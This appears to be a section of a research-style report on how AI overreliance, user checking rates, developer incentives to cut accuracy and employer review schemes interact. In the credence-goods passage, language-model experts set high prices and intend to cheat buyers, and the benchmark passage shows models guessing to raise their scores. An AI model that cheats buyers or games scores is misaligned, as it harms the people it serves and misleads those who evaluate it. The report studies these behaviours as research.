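### When users copy each other's trust

People may also stop checking because others have. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulated 400 people who repeatedly chose to solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer, or use the AI and check its answer. They learned from experience how good the AI was and could see what their neighbours in a network did.

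Exchanging experiences made people's trust in the AI more alike but didn't change how much they relied on it overall. Social proof, which makes accepting unverified answers more attractive the more neighbours do so, reduced checking. With a poor AI and hard tasks, the share of decisions in which people verified the answer fell from 0.292 to 0.004. Harmful reliance, which weights unverified answers by how wrong they were, rose from 0.303 to 0.513. The AI was equally poor in both cases, so better answers don't explain the fall in checking.

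The decline was gradual and didn't depend on whether people started out trusting or suspicious. Removing the social pressure should therefore bring checking back. Biswas also tried three remedies at a moderate level of social proof, where people checked 4 percent of the time. Cutting the cost of checking by three-quarters raised this only to 12 percent, and weakening social proof raised it to 17 percent. Making other people's checking visible raised it to 100 percent, but this isn't a fair comparison, because Biswas made the influence of visible checking more than three times as strong as the social proof it counteracted. Weaker versions of this remedy restored checking only partially.

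The AI's quality never changes in this model, so it can't show what happens when a developer responds to the lack of checking. To include that response, suppose in the running example that checking feels wasteful or awkward when nobody else does it, which adds $1 to its cost. Users then won't resume checking until errors reach 4 percent, instead of 2. This social pressure also makes the swings grow, because each user who stops checking makes it less attractive for the rest. If the pressure added more than $4, nobody would resume checking even if the developer put low effort into every answer, so checking and accuracy would fall without recovering.

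### Telling a cycle from a decline

A low checking rate at a single moment could be the low point of a cycle, part of a lasting decline, or a response to better AI. Researchers would have to track both the checking rate and the true error rate over time, on comparable questions, to tell these apart. In a cycle, checking keeps falling after errors begin to rise, then recovers while errors are still high. In a lasting decline, errors rise past the level at which checking is worthwhile, but checking doesn't recover. If AI has improved enough to make checking unnecessary, errors stay low after checking stops.

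*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) gives reasons why checking might not recover. Careful users may fall behind colleagues who accept every answer, and feel forced to stop checking too. People who rely on AI may also lose the ability to judge its answers. Hila calls this outcome "delegation lock-in" and contrasts it with "stratified assurance", in which a lasting minority of careful users prevents full lock-in. The paper is conceptual and has no data on which outcome is more likely.

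To help answer this question, an employer could plant more errors in AI answers for a few weeks and see whether staff who had stopped checking started again. If they didn't, testing whether they could still find errors when told to look would show whether they had lost the skill or just the habit. Making colleagues' checks visible would test whether social pressure was responsible, as Biswas's model implies.

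These tests cover only the users' half of the loop. To show that developers respond too, researchers would have to send a fixed set of questions to the same commercial service at regular intervals and see whether accuracy fell after customers began to check less. New AI releases would complicate this, because they can change accuracy for unrelated reasons. The study would also have to last longer than one full cycle, and the inspection-game models don't predict how long a cycle lasts.

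## What do developers save by cutting accuracy, and what do they lose when caught?

Users in the running example check 22 percent of answers because low effort saves the developer 2 cents per answer and a caught error costs it $1. Both figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If the saving were a tenth of a cent, checking 1.1 percent of answers would deter low effort. If the penalty were 20 cents, even checking every answer would not deter it. Public evidence about the real values is indirect, and it is more informative about where the savings come from than about how large they are.

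### Where the savings come from

Many language models generate long reasoning before they answer. More reasoning usually improves the answer but takes more computation, so a developer can save by shortening the reasoning or by sending the question to a smaller model.

How users pay determines whether a developer profits from using less computation. Subscribers pay the same fee however much computation an answer takes, so the developer keeps whatever it saves. When users pay per token, a shorter answer also brings in less money. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, therefore expect subscriptions to encourage lower quality and per-token pricing to encourage wordiness. A developer paid per token can still gain by running a cheaper model than the one it charges for.

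*Contracting for LLM Delegation* shows how the choice of model and the amount of computation interact when the customer sees only the quality of the result. The supplier receives a share α of the result's value and buys tokens until the next one costs more than it earns. Its accuracy is then

M × (1 − τ/α),

where M is the highest accuracy the model can reach and τ is the smallest share at which the supplier would use that model at all. Suppose a cheap model has a ceiling of 60 percent and a τ of 5 percent, while a better one has a ceiling of 90 percent and a τ of 10 percent. The supplier uses the cheap model until its share reaches about 42 percent, then switches, and accuracy jumps from 53 to 68 percent. With these invented figures, the customer does best by paying just enough to trigger the switch. A slightly lower payment would cost the customer 15 points of accuracy, whereas a supplier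 with only one model would cut back gradually.

Unlike computation, training data and testing have costs that don't grow with the number of answers. Suppose a $200,000 testing programme would reduce errors from 10 to 1 percent. A developer that sells ten million answers would save 2 cents per answer by skipping it, but one that sells a billion would save only 0.02 cents. Users would have to check 22 percent of answers to make the tests worthwhile for the first developer and 0.22 percent for the second. Large developers should therefore be less tempted to skip tests than to skimp on computation, which saves money on every answer.

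### Changes to default settings

On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort of Claude Code, its programming assistant, from high to medium. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that high effort sometimes took so long that the program appeared frozen. In the company's own tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results with much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic told users about the change within the program and let them switch back to high effort, but most kept the new default. Anthropic restored the old default on April 7 after complaints about quality.

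According to Fortune (2026), people who paid for the Pro versions of Anthropic's desktop app and its Cowork product couldn't change the default effort level at the time. Anthropic planned to test high effort as the default for its Teams and Enterprise customers. Losing one of those customers would probably cost it more than losing an individual subscriber.

Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reported that users suspected Anthropic of saving computing capacity for other models, which the company denied. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen still treat the change as preliminary evidence that AI systems act as if they were maximising their provider's profit. The episode is consistent with that view but doesn't establish it, because less reasoning not only saves the provider money but also shortens waits and helps subscribers stay within their usage limits.

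The reversal is evidence that a developer can respond to dissatisfied users within about five weeks. It doesn't show that developers respond to checking itself, because people who use AI to write software often find its mistakes just by running the code.

Anthropic also found two faults it hadn't intended. A bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and Anthropic took 15 days to fix it. An instruction to keep answers short had shown no problem in several weeks of tests, but Anthropic removed it after four days, when a broader set of tests showed a 3 percent drop on one evaluation. Anthropic says it struggled at first to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. A developer may therefore not know that its error rate has risen, a possibility the running example rules out.

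OpenAI has made similar changes to ChatGPT. On September 17, 2025, it let users choose how long the model thinks and made "Standard" the default, according to Devicebase's *Voice Updates* (2025), a copy of the company's release notes. The default for Plus subscribers had been the longer "Extended" setting, and they could switch back to it. BGR's *GPT-5's Thinking Speed Update Lets You Decide How Long ChatGPT Should Reason* quotes OpenAI's explanation that users had sometimes found the model too slow.

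A default can also change the model and the effort level together. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), some Plus and Pro subscribers may see GPT-6.1 Terra at medium effort in a default preset instead of GPT-6.1 Sol at light effort. Subscribers can't tell from the effort label alone whether their answers will be better or worse.

Both companies announced these changes, so they aren't examples of developers secretly reducing effort. But most Claude Code users kept the default even after Anthropic made the setting more prominent, so a developer can openly set the effort level for most of its users by choosing the default.

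### Can users tell which model answered?

Secret changes would be hard to prove. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested ways to detect a provider that substitutes a cheaper model for the one it sells. Earlier researchers had trained software to tell models apart by their style, with about 98 percent accuracy for unrelated models and 80 percent for different sizes of the same model family. When Cai and colleagues applied this method to models running at lower numerical precision, it did no better than chance.

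Asking the model what it was didn't help either. The answers usually included the model's family and developer, but fewer than 5 percent of questions about size or precision produced a reliable answer. A statistical comparison of many responses worked better on one large model, but it did no better than chance when the substitute handled only a fifth of the requests. Honest providers can also look suspicious, because different software and hardware produce slightly different text from the same model.

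The strongest software method compares the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next token. The auditor needs those probabilities from the provider and a copy of the original model, so outsiders can't use the method on a model that its developer keeps private. Special processors that certify which model ran would be more reliable, and they are an alternative to the cryptographic proof that Guo and colleagues propose. These processors slowed token output by less than 3 percent when the system handled 64 requests at once, but providers would have to choose to use them.

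Cai and colleagues set up the substitutions themselves, so their results don't show how often real providers cheat. The substitutions that are hardest to detect may do little harm. On a broad knowledge test, a large Llama model scored 78.2 percent in its original form and 77.8 percent at lower precision. But a smaller Llama model fell from 20.4 to 15.2 percent on a mathematics test.

Even a small loss of accuracy can cost users much more than it saves the developer. If lower precision added one error in every 300 answers, each user in the running example would lose about 17 cents per answer. But with a $1 penalty, the developer would choose the lower precision whenever it saved more than a third of a cent per answer, even if users checked everything.

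Users can't detect every kind of cheating by checking answers. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, show that a provider paid by the token gains by overstating the number of tokens used. A model might produce the word "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", while the provider charges for four shorter ones. The user can't tell because the text is identical. A price per character would remove this incentive.

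An auditor with access to the model's next-token probabilities could detect the overcharging. In experiments in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025), the auditor needed fewer than about 70 responses, while keeping the risk of accusing an honest provider below 5 percent. The paper cites the EU's AI Act as a sign that such access is realistic, because the Act lets market surveillance authorities see the source code of high-risk systems when other tests aren't enough. Both papers show that providers have an incentive to overcharge, but neither documents a provider doing so.

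### How much is a returning customer worth?

For many AI services, the main penalty for a caught error may be the loss of a customer. In 1981, the economists Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler explained how this threat can keep quality up when nobody can enforce a seller's promises. The price has to exceed the cost of good work by enough that keeping a customer earns the seller more than cheating once, because a seller that only covers its costs loses nothing when a customer leaves.

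The $1 penalty in the running example could be the loss of a 1-cent profit on each of 100 future answers. If the customer would have asked only ten more questions, the penalty would be 10 cents, too little to deter low effort even if users checked every answer. With ten questions left, the developer would need to make a profit of at least 2.2 cents per answer to be deterred if users checked everything, and at least 10 cents if they checked 22 percent. The less users check, the more they have to pay above cost to give the developer a reason to be accurate.

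Iyidogan and Ozkes build this premium into their market of firms that check and resell AI answers. Effort a reduces a model's error rate from h₀ to

h₀ × exp(−0.7 × a)

and costs a²/8 per answer. The firm values the next period's profit at 95 percent of the current one's, and a customer who receives an error never returns. Effort rises with the share of customers who have a lot to lose, then levels off at about 1.97.

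At that level, checking costs 0.49 per answer, measured in units of what a correct answer is worth to a customer with little at stake. It reduces the cheaper model's errors from 20 to 5 percent. The paper puts the error rate after checking below 2 percent, but its formula gives 5 percent for this model and 3 percent for the more accurate one. Checking is worthwhile only if the firm makes a profit of 0.33 per answer, so it charges about 0.87. Each customer is then worth 3.4 in present and future profit. If the firm skipped its checks for one answer, it would save 0.49, but the chance of losing the customer would rise by 15 percentage points, an expected loss of the same size.

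At a price of 0.87, customers with little at stake gain almost nothing from the service. This is probably why effort stops rising, since any further improvement would cost more than they would pay.

In the formula, the profit the firm needs also depends on how many errors customers notice. If they noticed only half, the firm would need a profit of 0.50 per answer to sustain the same effort. The price would rise to 1.04, and customers with little at stake would stop buying.

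### Markets where buyers cannot judge quality

Economists call a service a credence good when buyers can't tell even afterwards whether it was good, as with many car repairs and some medical treatment. In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) ran experiments on such markets with people and language models as the experts. Each group of four experts and four buyers played only once, so no expert could earn a reputation.

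A buyer had either a big or a small problem, each equally likely, and didn't know which. A solution was worth 10 to the buyer. One treatment cost the expert 6 and solved either problem, while another cost 2 and solved only the small one. A buyer who stayed out of the market received 1.6. Without any rules, a selfish expert should always provide the cheap treatment. Competition should bring its price down to 3, leaving the buyer an average of 2 and the expert 1. Together they would gain 3 per buyer, half of what they would gain if every problem received the right treatment.

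When language models played both experts and buyers, they completed no successful trades unless experts were liable for solving the problem. The model experts set high prices and intended to cheat, and the model buyers did not buy. Markets among people did better than theory predicts because some experts were honest and buyers were more trusting. Liability improved those markets further, but letting buyers verify which treatment they had received did not. When people bought from language models, the models generally earned more than human experts, at the buyers' expense.

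The models' behaviour also depended on the goals their operators gave them. In another experiment, human experts could hand their decisions to a model and choose its objective. Many chose one that favoured the total gain over their own profit. When buyers could see the objective, these experts drew customers away from selfish ones, and the market worked well even without liability. The improvement disappeared when the objective was hidden from buyers.

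The liability rule in these experiments forced experts to solve the problem, so it was much stricter than a legal system in which a dissatisfied customer has to sue. The results therefore support enforceable responsibility more than they support any particular law.

### Refunds, courts and regulators

Refunds are usually small compared with the harm an error can do. After problems with Claude Code, Anthropic reset all subscribers' usage limits, which gave them more use of the product but didn't compensate them for work the errors spoiled.

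Courts can order larger payments, though not always from the company that built the model. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$650 in damages because a chatbot on its website had misinformed him about a discount for bereaved travellers. The airline argued that the correct rule appeared elsewhere on the site, but the tribunal said customers shouldn't have to check one part of a company's website against another.

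In May 2025, OpenAI won a defamation case in the US state of Georgia. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. The journalist checked, didn't believe the claim and never published it. The court found that OpenAI's warnings about errors would have kept a reasonable reader from taking the statement as fact, and that Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he was harmed.

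The Georgia case suggests that lawsuits work differently from lost custom. The developer in the running example pays when a user catches an error, but damages usually depend on harm, which a timely check prevents. Suppose damages were the only penalty and the developer paid $50 for one in every hundred uncaught errors. If nobody checked, low effort would save it 2 cents per answer but add 4.5 cents in damages, so it would choose high effort and users would have no reason to check. If everybody checked, errors would do no harm and the developer would pay nothing, so it would choose low effort and users would have to keep checking. Both outcomes are stable, and the developer prefers low effort once users check more than about 56 percent of answers.

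The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and explicitly covers software. Victims don't have to prove negligence. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective if its technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. These rules matter for AI because outsiders can't easily observe a developer's effort.

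But the directive covers only some losses from AI errors. Individuals can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, with exceptions for professional use. A $50 loss from bad financial advice wouldn't qualify. The directive's recitals also exclude information from the definition of a product, so courts may have to decide whether a wrong answer is a software defect or just incorrect information. The directive could therefore substantially raise the penalty for dangerous medical advice but leave it unchanged for most everyday mistakes.

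### When other people find the errors

Some errors come to light without a deliberate check, because a program crashes, a client complains or a journalist investigates. If a share s of the errors in unchecked answers costs the developer the usual penalty, the developer is indifferent between high and low effort when

y + (1 − y) × s = g / ((e_L − e_H) × F) = 22 percent.

If 10 percent of these errors are discovered, users have to check only about 14 percent of answers. The next table shows other values for identical users and for users whose checking thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 10 percent.

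| Errors that surface without a check | Identical users: checking, errors | Differing users: checking, errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22%, 2% | 22%, 2.2% |
| 5% | 18%, 2% | 18%, 1.8% |
| 10% | 14%, 2% | 14%, 1.4% |
| 20% | 3%, 2% | 10%, 1% |
| 25% | 0%, 1% | 10%, 1% |

If users are identical, outside discoveries replace their own checks until the share passes 22 percent, so each user still loses an average of $1.00 per answer. Above 22 percent, the loss falls to 50 cents. If users differ from one another, they benefit from even a small share.

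These figures assume that errors surface too late to protect the user. If 10 percent of them surfaced in time to prevent the loss, a check would be slightly less valuable. Identical users would then accept an error rate of 2.2 percent, so the share of answers that cause harm would stay the same.

If errors become public, as Facebook's change of terms did, far fewer have to be discovered to deter a developer from cutting accuracy. If each error that reached the news cost the developer $100 in lost business, one error in 450 reaching the news would be enough. But a developer that knows which mistakes attract attention can concentrate on preventing those. Users would then do best to check the answers whose errors would otherwise go unnoticed, such as a plausible summary of a document that nobody else will read.

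### Benchmarks that reward guessing

Benchmarks, which are sets of test questions with known answers, let outsiders find errors before users encounter them. But their scoring can encourage guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and three co-authors observed that most prominent benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses at random among four options therefore scores a quarter of a point on average, instead of the zero it would get for saying "I don't know".

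OpenAI compared two of its models on a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, was right 24 percent of the time and wrong 75 percent, because it almost never declined to answer. The newer model, GPT-5-thinking-mini, was right 22 percent of the time and wrong only 26 percent. The usual scoring, which counts only right answers, puts the older model ahead, although it made almost three times as many errors.

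Kalai and his co-authors propose telling the model how confident it should be before answering, and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. If the model should answer only when its confidence is at least t, the penalty should be t/(1 − t) points. A threshold of 75 percent implies a penalty of 3 points. Users in the running example want a warning whenever the chance of an error exceeds 2 percent, which implies a threshold of 98 percent and a penalty of 49 points.

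Some benchmarks have since moved in this direction. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced a test called AA-Omniscience, which subtracts a point for a wrong answer and nothing for declining. This still rewards a guess that is more likely right than wrong, while a user with $50 at stake needs answers that are much more likely to be right than that.

Developers also publish their own error rates. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* reports 30 percent fewer responses with errors than for the previous model, on questions taken from real ChatGPT use. OpenAI ran the test at maximum reasoning effort with a search tool, and used other AI models to find the errors. The error rate may be different at ChatGPT's default thinking time.

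## What happens when the checker is an employee?

In the running example, the person who bears the cost of checking also bears the loss from an uncaught error. At work, these are often different people. A junior lawyer spends time reviewing an AI-drafted contract, but the firm loses the client if the draft is wrong. The employee bears the checking cost k of $1, in time or effort, and the employer bears the error loss L of $50.

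An employee who loses nothing from an error has no financial reason to check, however often the AI is wrong. The employer has to provide that reason, but it can't see how carefully the employee checked or how much effort the developer made. It can't infer either from the finished answer, because a right answer may have come from the AI or from the employee's correction, and a wrong one may mean that the developer, the employee or both put in less effort.

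### Paying for correct answers

The employer could pay a bonus R for every finished answer that turns out to be correct. If a check always finds and fixes an error, an employee who checks everything always earns the bonus, while one who checks nothing earns it only when the AI was right. Checking therefore adds e × R to the employee's average pay and costs k, so R must be at least k/e to make checking worthwhile.

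| AI's error rate | What a check saves the employer on average | Bonus needed per correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5.00 | $10 |
| 1% | $0.50 | $100 |
| 0.1% | $0.05 | $1,000 |

Each time the AI's error rate falls tenfold, a check becomes worth a tenth as much to the employer, but the bonus needed to motivate the employee to check becomes ten times as large. Most of that bonus pays for the AI's work rather than the employee's checking. At an error rate of 1 percent, an employee who never checked would still collect an average of $99 per answer.

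Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this problem the human-AI contracting paradox, which is also the title of their 2025 working paper (SSRN 5962739). Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* lists three ways a firm might respond: limit or delay its use of AI, rely on AI entirely and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

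Choosing a less reliable AI can be rational if errors are very expensive. Suppose an uncaught error costs the employer $10,000. If the AI is wrong 10 percent of the time, the employer pays $10 per answer and every error is caught. If it is wrong 1 percent of the time, the employer loses $100 per answer, whether it pays for checks or accepts the errors. Its costs fall back to $10 only at an error rate of 0.1 percent, when it accepts the errors instead of paying for checks. The employer would therefore prefer an error rate of 10 percent to any rate between 0.1 and 10 percent. According to *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), Guan and colleagues also found that the most accurate machine may not give the best overall result once people respond to it.

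The employer gains by paying the bonus only if k/e is less than e × L, which means the error rate must be above the square root of k/L. With the usual $50 loss, that threshold is about 14 percent, whereas a user who bears both costs would check at any error rate above 2 percent.

These figures assume that an employee's pay can't be negative. At an error rate of 10 percent, the employer could in principle charge the employee $9 to review an answer and pay $10 if the result was correct. This would motivate the employee to check, at a net cost to the employer of $1. At 0.1 percent, the charge would have to be $999, and few employees would risk losing that much over a single missed error.

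### Can a more complicated bonus help?

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, ask whether any payment based on accuracy can avoid this problem. They write p for the AI's error rate. An employee who makes effort a finds and corrects an error with probability q(a), at a personal cost of c(a). The accuracy of the finished work is then

A = 1 − p × (1 − q(a)).

If the bonus is a fixed amount R per correct answer and the employee is indifferent to risk, the employee works up to the point where

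R × p × q′(a) = c′(a).

The left side is how much slightly more effort adds to the checker's expected pay, and the right side is how much it adds to the checker's burden. As p shrinks, R has to grow in proportion to 1/p to keep effort the same. Rewarding only a random sample of answers doesn't help, because the bonus for each sampled answer then has to be larger.

Yin and Su's proof with Li also covers more complicated rules, such as extra pay for near-perfect accuracy. Let V(A) be what the expected pay is worth to the employee at accuracy A. To sustain a minimum level of effort, V must rise by at least C/(1 − A) for each unit of accuracy, where C is a constant that depends on that minimum. Adding up these increases gives

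V(A) ≥ C × ln(1/(1 − A)) ≥ C × ln(1/p).

This lower limit is 2.3 × C at an error rate of 10 percent, 4.6 × C at 1 percent and 6.9 × C at 0.1 percent. As the error rate p falls, the limit grows without bound, though much more slowly than 1/p.

However, the proof requires the same pay rule to work at every error rate. An employer that knows the AI's error rate can avoid the problem by rewarding flawless batches and making the batches longer when errors are rarer. At an error rate of 0.1 percent, a batch of 1,000 unchecked answers has a 37 percent chance of containing no errors. A bonus of $1,600 for a flawless batch is enough to make checking all 1,000 answers worthwhile, which works out to $1.60 per answer instead of $1,000. With an error rate of 1 percent and batches of 100, the cost per answer is about the same. But the employer has to find out whether every answer is right, and an employee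 who misses one error loses the whole bonus.

### Knowing where the AI is likely to fail

Employers can also reduce the cost by directing employees to the answers most likely to be wrong. Suppose the AI is wrong 1 percent of the time, but all its errors are in a recognisable tenth of its answers. One in ten of those answers is wrong, so a $10 bonus is enough, and only those answers need it. The average cost falls from $100 per answer to $1.

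This is why Bastani and Cachon favour AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon describes knowing when to let the AI take a task as a "third skill", separate from reviewing or fixing its output.

An AI's stated confidence can provide some of this guidance. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested AI on six kinds of document work in financial services. When the AI gave no confidence levels, reviewers had no basis for skipping anything and would have had to inspect all of its output. When it cited sources and stated its confidence, they would have had to inspect about 49 percent to keep remaining errors below 1 percent. Errors stayed below that level in 17 of 20 set-ups. Most of the documents were synthetic and cleaner than real ones, so reviewers may need to inspect more in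 practice.

### Rewarding employees for finding seeded errors

Yin and colleagues propose seeding the work with known errors. For a random share ρ of tasks, the employer shows the employee an AI answer that it knows to be wrong, and pays a bonus b if the employee corrects it. The employee then works up to the point where

ρ × μ(b) × q′(a) = c′(a),

where μ(b) is what the bonus is worth to the employee. The AI's error rate p has dropped out. The answer in a seeded task is always wrong, and the employer decides how often such tasks appear. Since the employee can't tell which tasks are seeded, the same effort goes into all of them.

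In the running example, if 5 percent of tasks are seeded, a $20 bonus makes a check worth its $1 cost. The employer pays an average of $1 per task, whether the AI is wrong 10 percent or 0.1 percent of the time. An employee who never checks earns no bonus. Ordinary test questions with known answers work less well, because the AI usually gets them right and an employee can pass by accepting its answer.

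Yin and colleagues tested the method on data labelling, where people correct an AI's labels and researchers use the results to estimate statistics. Seeding, combined with a better choice of which items to label, cut the budget needed for equally precise estimates by about 80 percent on survey data and 70 percent on protein data. But the workers were simulated using the model's formulas, so the experiments don't show how real employees would respond.

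*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found that bonuses linked to the AI's confidence improved the joint performance of people and AI. But the bonuses also increased mental load, and people completed fewer tasks. They could also lead people to rely less on the AI when it was clearly better than they were.

### When employees recognise the seeded errors

Seeding fails if employees can recognise the seeded tasks without checking. Suppose 5 percent of tasks are seeded and an employee can spot 80 percent of those at a glance. Only about 1 percent of the remaining tasks are seeded, so checking one costs $1 and earns an average bonus of 21 cents. The employee therefore corrects the obvious cases, collects 80 percent of the bonuses and checks nothing else. To make checking the other tasks worthwhile, the employer would have to raise the bonus from $20 to about $96.

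Yin and colleagues suggest that an employer can get realistic errors by altering the AI's answers or by reusing genuine mistakes that people have already corrected. Altering answers is easy to do on a large scale but may leave recognisable patterns. Reused mistakes look more natural, but somebody has already found them all, so they may be easier to spot than the ones people still miss.

Airports have long used a similar method called threat image projection, which inserts pre-recorded X-ray images of guns, bombs and other weapons into images of passengers' luggage. Screeners then learn whether they found the threat. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who miss too many of these images must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

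Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate 600 such images. The screeners judged 34 percent unrealistic in some way. Some weapons seemed to pass through other objects, and others lay where no attacker would hide them. The share was 65 percent when the system projected a weapon onto loose items in a tray, but 8 percent when it used a bag. The screeners were looking for flaws, so they might notice fewer during normal work. Still, screeners at that airport found 88 percent of the inserted threats, and some of that success may have come from recognising fakes.

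The best evidence on whether inserted threats help people find real ones comes from laboratories. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students search for a letter T that appeared in only a tenth of displays. The students found more of these Ts, with no increase in false alarms, when the researchers added displays with feedback, many or all of which contained a T. Later experiments suggested that the added targets worked by making targets seem more common, and that they mainly helped people find targets of the same kind. An employer that plants only wrong figures may therefore do little to help employees find invented sources.

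Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, found less benefit in simulated breast screening. They compared two people reading each image with one person reading it among many extra images that contained known targets. In the more realistic of their two experiments, the extra images led people to find more real targets but also to raise more false alarms. They found no convincing evidence that people had become better at telling images with targets from those without, and advised against a clinical trial. Each experiment had only about 14 initial readers, and the comparison was with double reading, not with a single unaided reader.

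False alarms also matter when setting pay. If employees earn a bonus for finding seeded errors and lose nothing for questioning correct answers, they have a reason to question too many answers.

### When using the AI suits the employee but not the employer

Many employees also decide whether to use AI, and the choice that is best for them can harm the employer, as it does in the example from Huang and colleagues. In that example, a success is worth 14 units more than a failure to the employee and 26 units more to the employer. The employer counts only 30 percent of any effort the employee saves.

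Suppose using the AI saves effort worth S and lowers the chance of success by D. The employee gains if S exceeds 14 × D, and the employer loses if 26 × D exceeds 0.3 × S, so their interests conflict when D is between about 1.2 and 7.1 percent of S.

Better checking skills can create this conflict. With the earlier success rates of 75 percent for the employee and 65 percent for the AI, an employee who can't find the AI's errors works alone. In the model, an employee who can find about 35 percent of them with a worthwhile amount of effort switches to using and checking the AI. The success rate falls to 74.1 percent, leaving the employer about 0.2 units worse off after counting its share of the saved effort. The employer gains from the switch only once the employee finds about 38 percent of the AI's errors. Training that improves an employee's checking only slightly could therefore make the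 employer worse off.

Huang and colleagues find that rewarding employees directly for checking reduces this problem if the employer can observe whether they check. In practice, software can record that an employee opened a source, but not whether they read it carefully.

### What seeded errors do to the developer's incentives

In the running example, an employer that pays only for correct answers wouldn't pay for checks even at a 10 percent error rate, because the bonus would cost $10 and save $5. The developer would then always choose low effort, so the employer would lose $5 per answer. A user who bears both costs loses only $1 per answer in the ordinary equilibrium.

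Seeding can give the developer a reason to be accurate again. Suppose the employer sends slightly more than 22 percent of answers to reviewers and seeds 5 percent of the tasks they see. The reviewers keep checking no matter how rare real errors become, so high effort is the developer's best choice. The employer then pays about 62 cents per answer for reviews and uncaught errors, plus the cost of preparing the seeded tasks. This assumes that the employer is an important enough customer to influence the developer, and that the developer can't tell which answers the reviewers will see.

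As long as seeding keeps the checking rate fixed, a higher penalty can also reduce errors, as in Becker's economics of crime. But the employer now faces the commitment problem. Once errors fall to 1 percent, checking a real answer costs the employer about $1.05, including the extra seeded tasks, and saves only 50 cents. The employer then has a reason to end the programme, even though the reviewers would have kept checking.

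The developer isn't penalized for seeded errors. It is still penalized only if the employer complains about real errors, demands a refund or switches to another developer. If staff correct all the errors without reporting them, the developer has no reason to make the AI more accurate.

Seeding can also help the employer notice when the developer cuts its effort. If reviewers find 80 percent of seeded errors and correct real errors in 0.8 percent of the other answers, the AI's true error rate is about 1 percent. This estimate is reliable only if seeded and real errors are equally hard to find. If reviewers recognise the seeded ones, the employer will overestimate the share of real errors they catch and conclude that the AI is more accurate than it is.

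## How much do people check AI output today?

In logs published by researchers and companies, people rarely open the sources behind AI answers, and they approve nearly every request from an AI agent to run a command. Logs are better evidence than surveys, because people may not remember or admit how little they check. But logs record only clicks, comments and approvals, so they miss checks that involve none of these.

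### Opening the sources

Google shows an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above some of its search results, with links to the pages it draws on. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 for the Pew Research Center. About 18 percent of searches produced a summary, and people clicked on one of its sources in about 1 percent of visits to pages with a summary. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of visits to those pages, compared with 15 percent for pages without a summary, and ended their browsing session in 26 percent of visits, compared with 16 percent.

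The differences remained after the researchers allowed for the wording of the search and each person's habits. But Google doesn't show summaries at random, so Chapekis and colleagues don't claim that the summaries caused the differences. They also collected the result pages in April, after the searches took place, so some people may have seen a different summary or none.

A click is only a rough sign that a user is checking the answer. Some people click because they want to read more, while others check by searching again. Many searches have so little at stake that reading a source isn't worth the time, even if errors are common.

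A 1 percent checking rate may be high enough when many people read the same summary. If each of a hundred readers checks 1 percent of the time, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one checks, far above the 22 percent needed to deter low effort in the running example. These checks deter low effort only if readers report the mistakes they find, and they don't help someone whose question nobody else has asked.

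People check little even when their task is to judge an answer. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to assess the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems, without mentioning the references. Students paid the most attention to ChatGPT's references, but hovered over only about 22 percent of them and clicked on about 12 percent. They were highly satisfied with most systems, including some with less accurate references. The sample is too small to give a reliable rate for any one system, and students may have felt able to judge some of the answers for themselves, such as why leaves change colour in autumn.

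AI summaries don't always reduce clicks. *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (2026) found no significant difference in how many results 30 people opened when they used a specialised search engine with and without AI summaries. Someone looking for academic papers usually needs the papers themselves. The study was also too small to rule out a moderate difference.

Survey results are more favourable. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people reported reviewing sources more often than asking a chatbot how confident it was, and described sources as evidence they could inspect. In the same project's experiment, people were most likely to feel they had enough information when the answer came with sources and wording that matched its confidence. Links may therefore reassure people who never open them. The paper suggests showing the relevant passage from each source next to the answer, which would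 make checking easier.

### Reviewing code written by AI

Programmers usually propose a change to shared code through a pull request, which someone else reviews before the change becomes part of the program. AI agents now submit pull requests too. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The study covers their 11,429 reviews from January to July 2025.

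Between the early and late periods of each person's reviews, the share that approved the code rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent. The increase looks larger when the first tenth of each person's reviews is compared with the last tenth.

| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approve the code | 27.9% | 42.4% |
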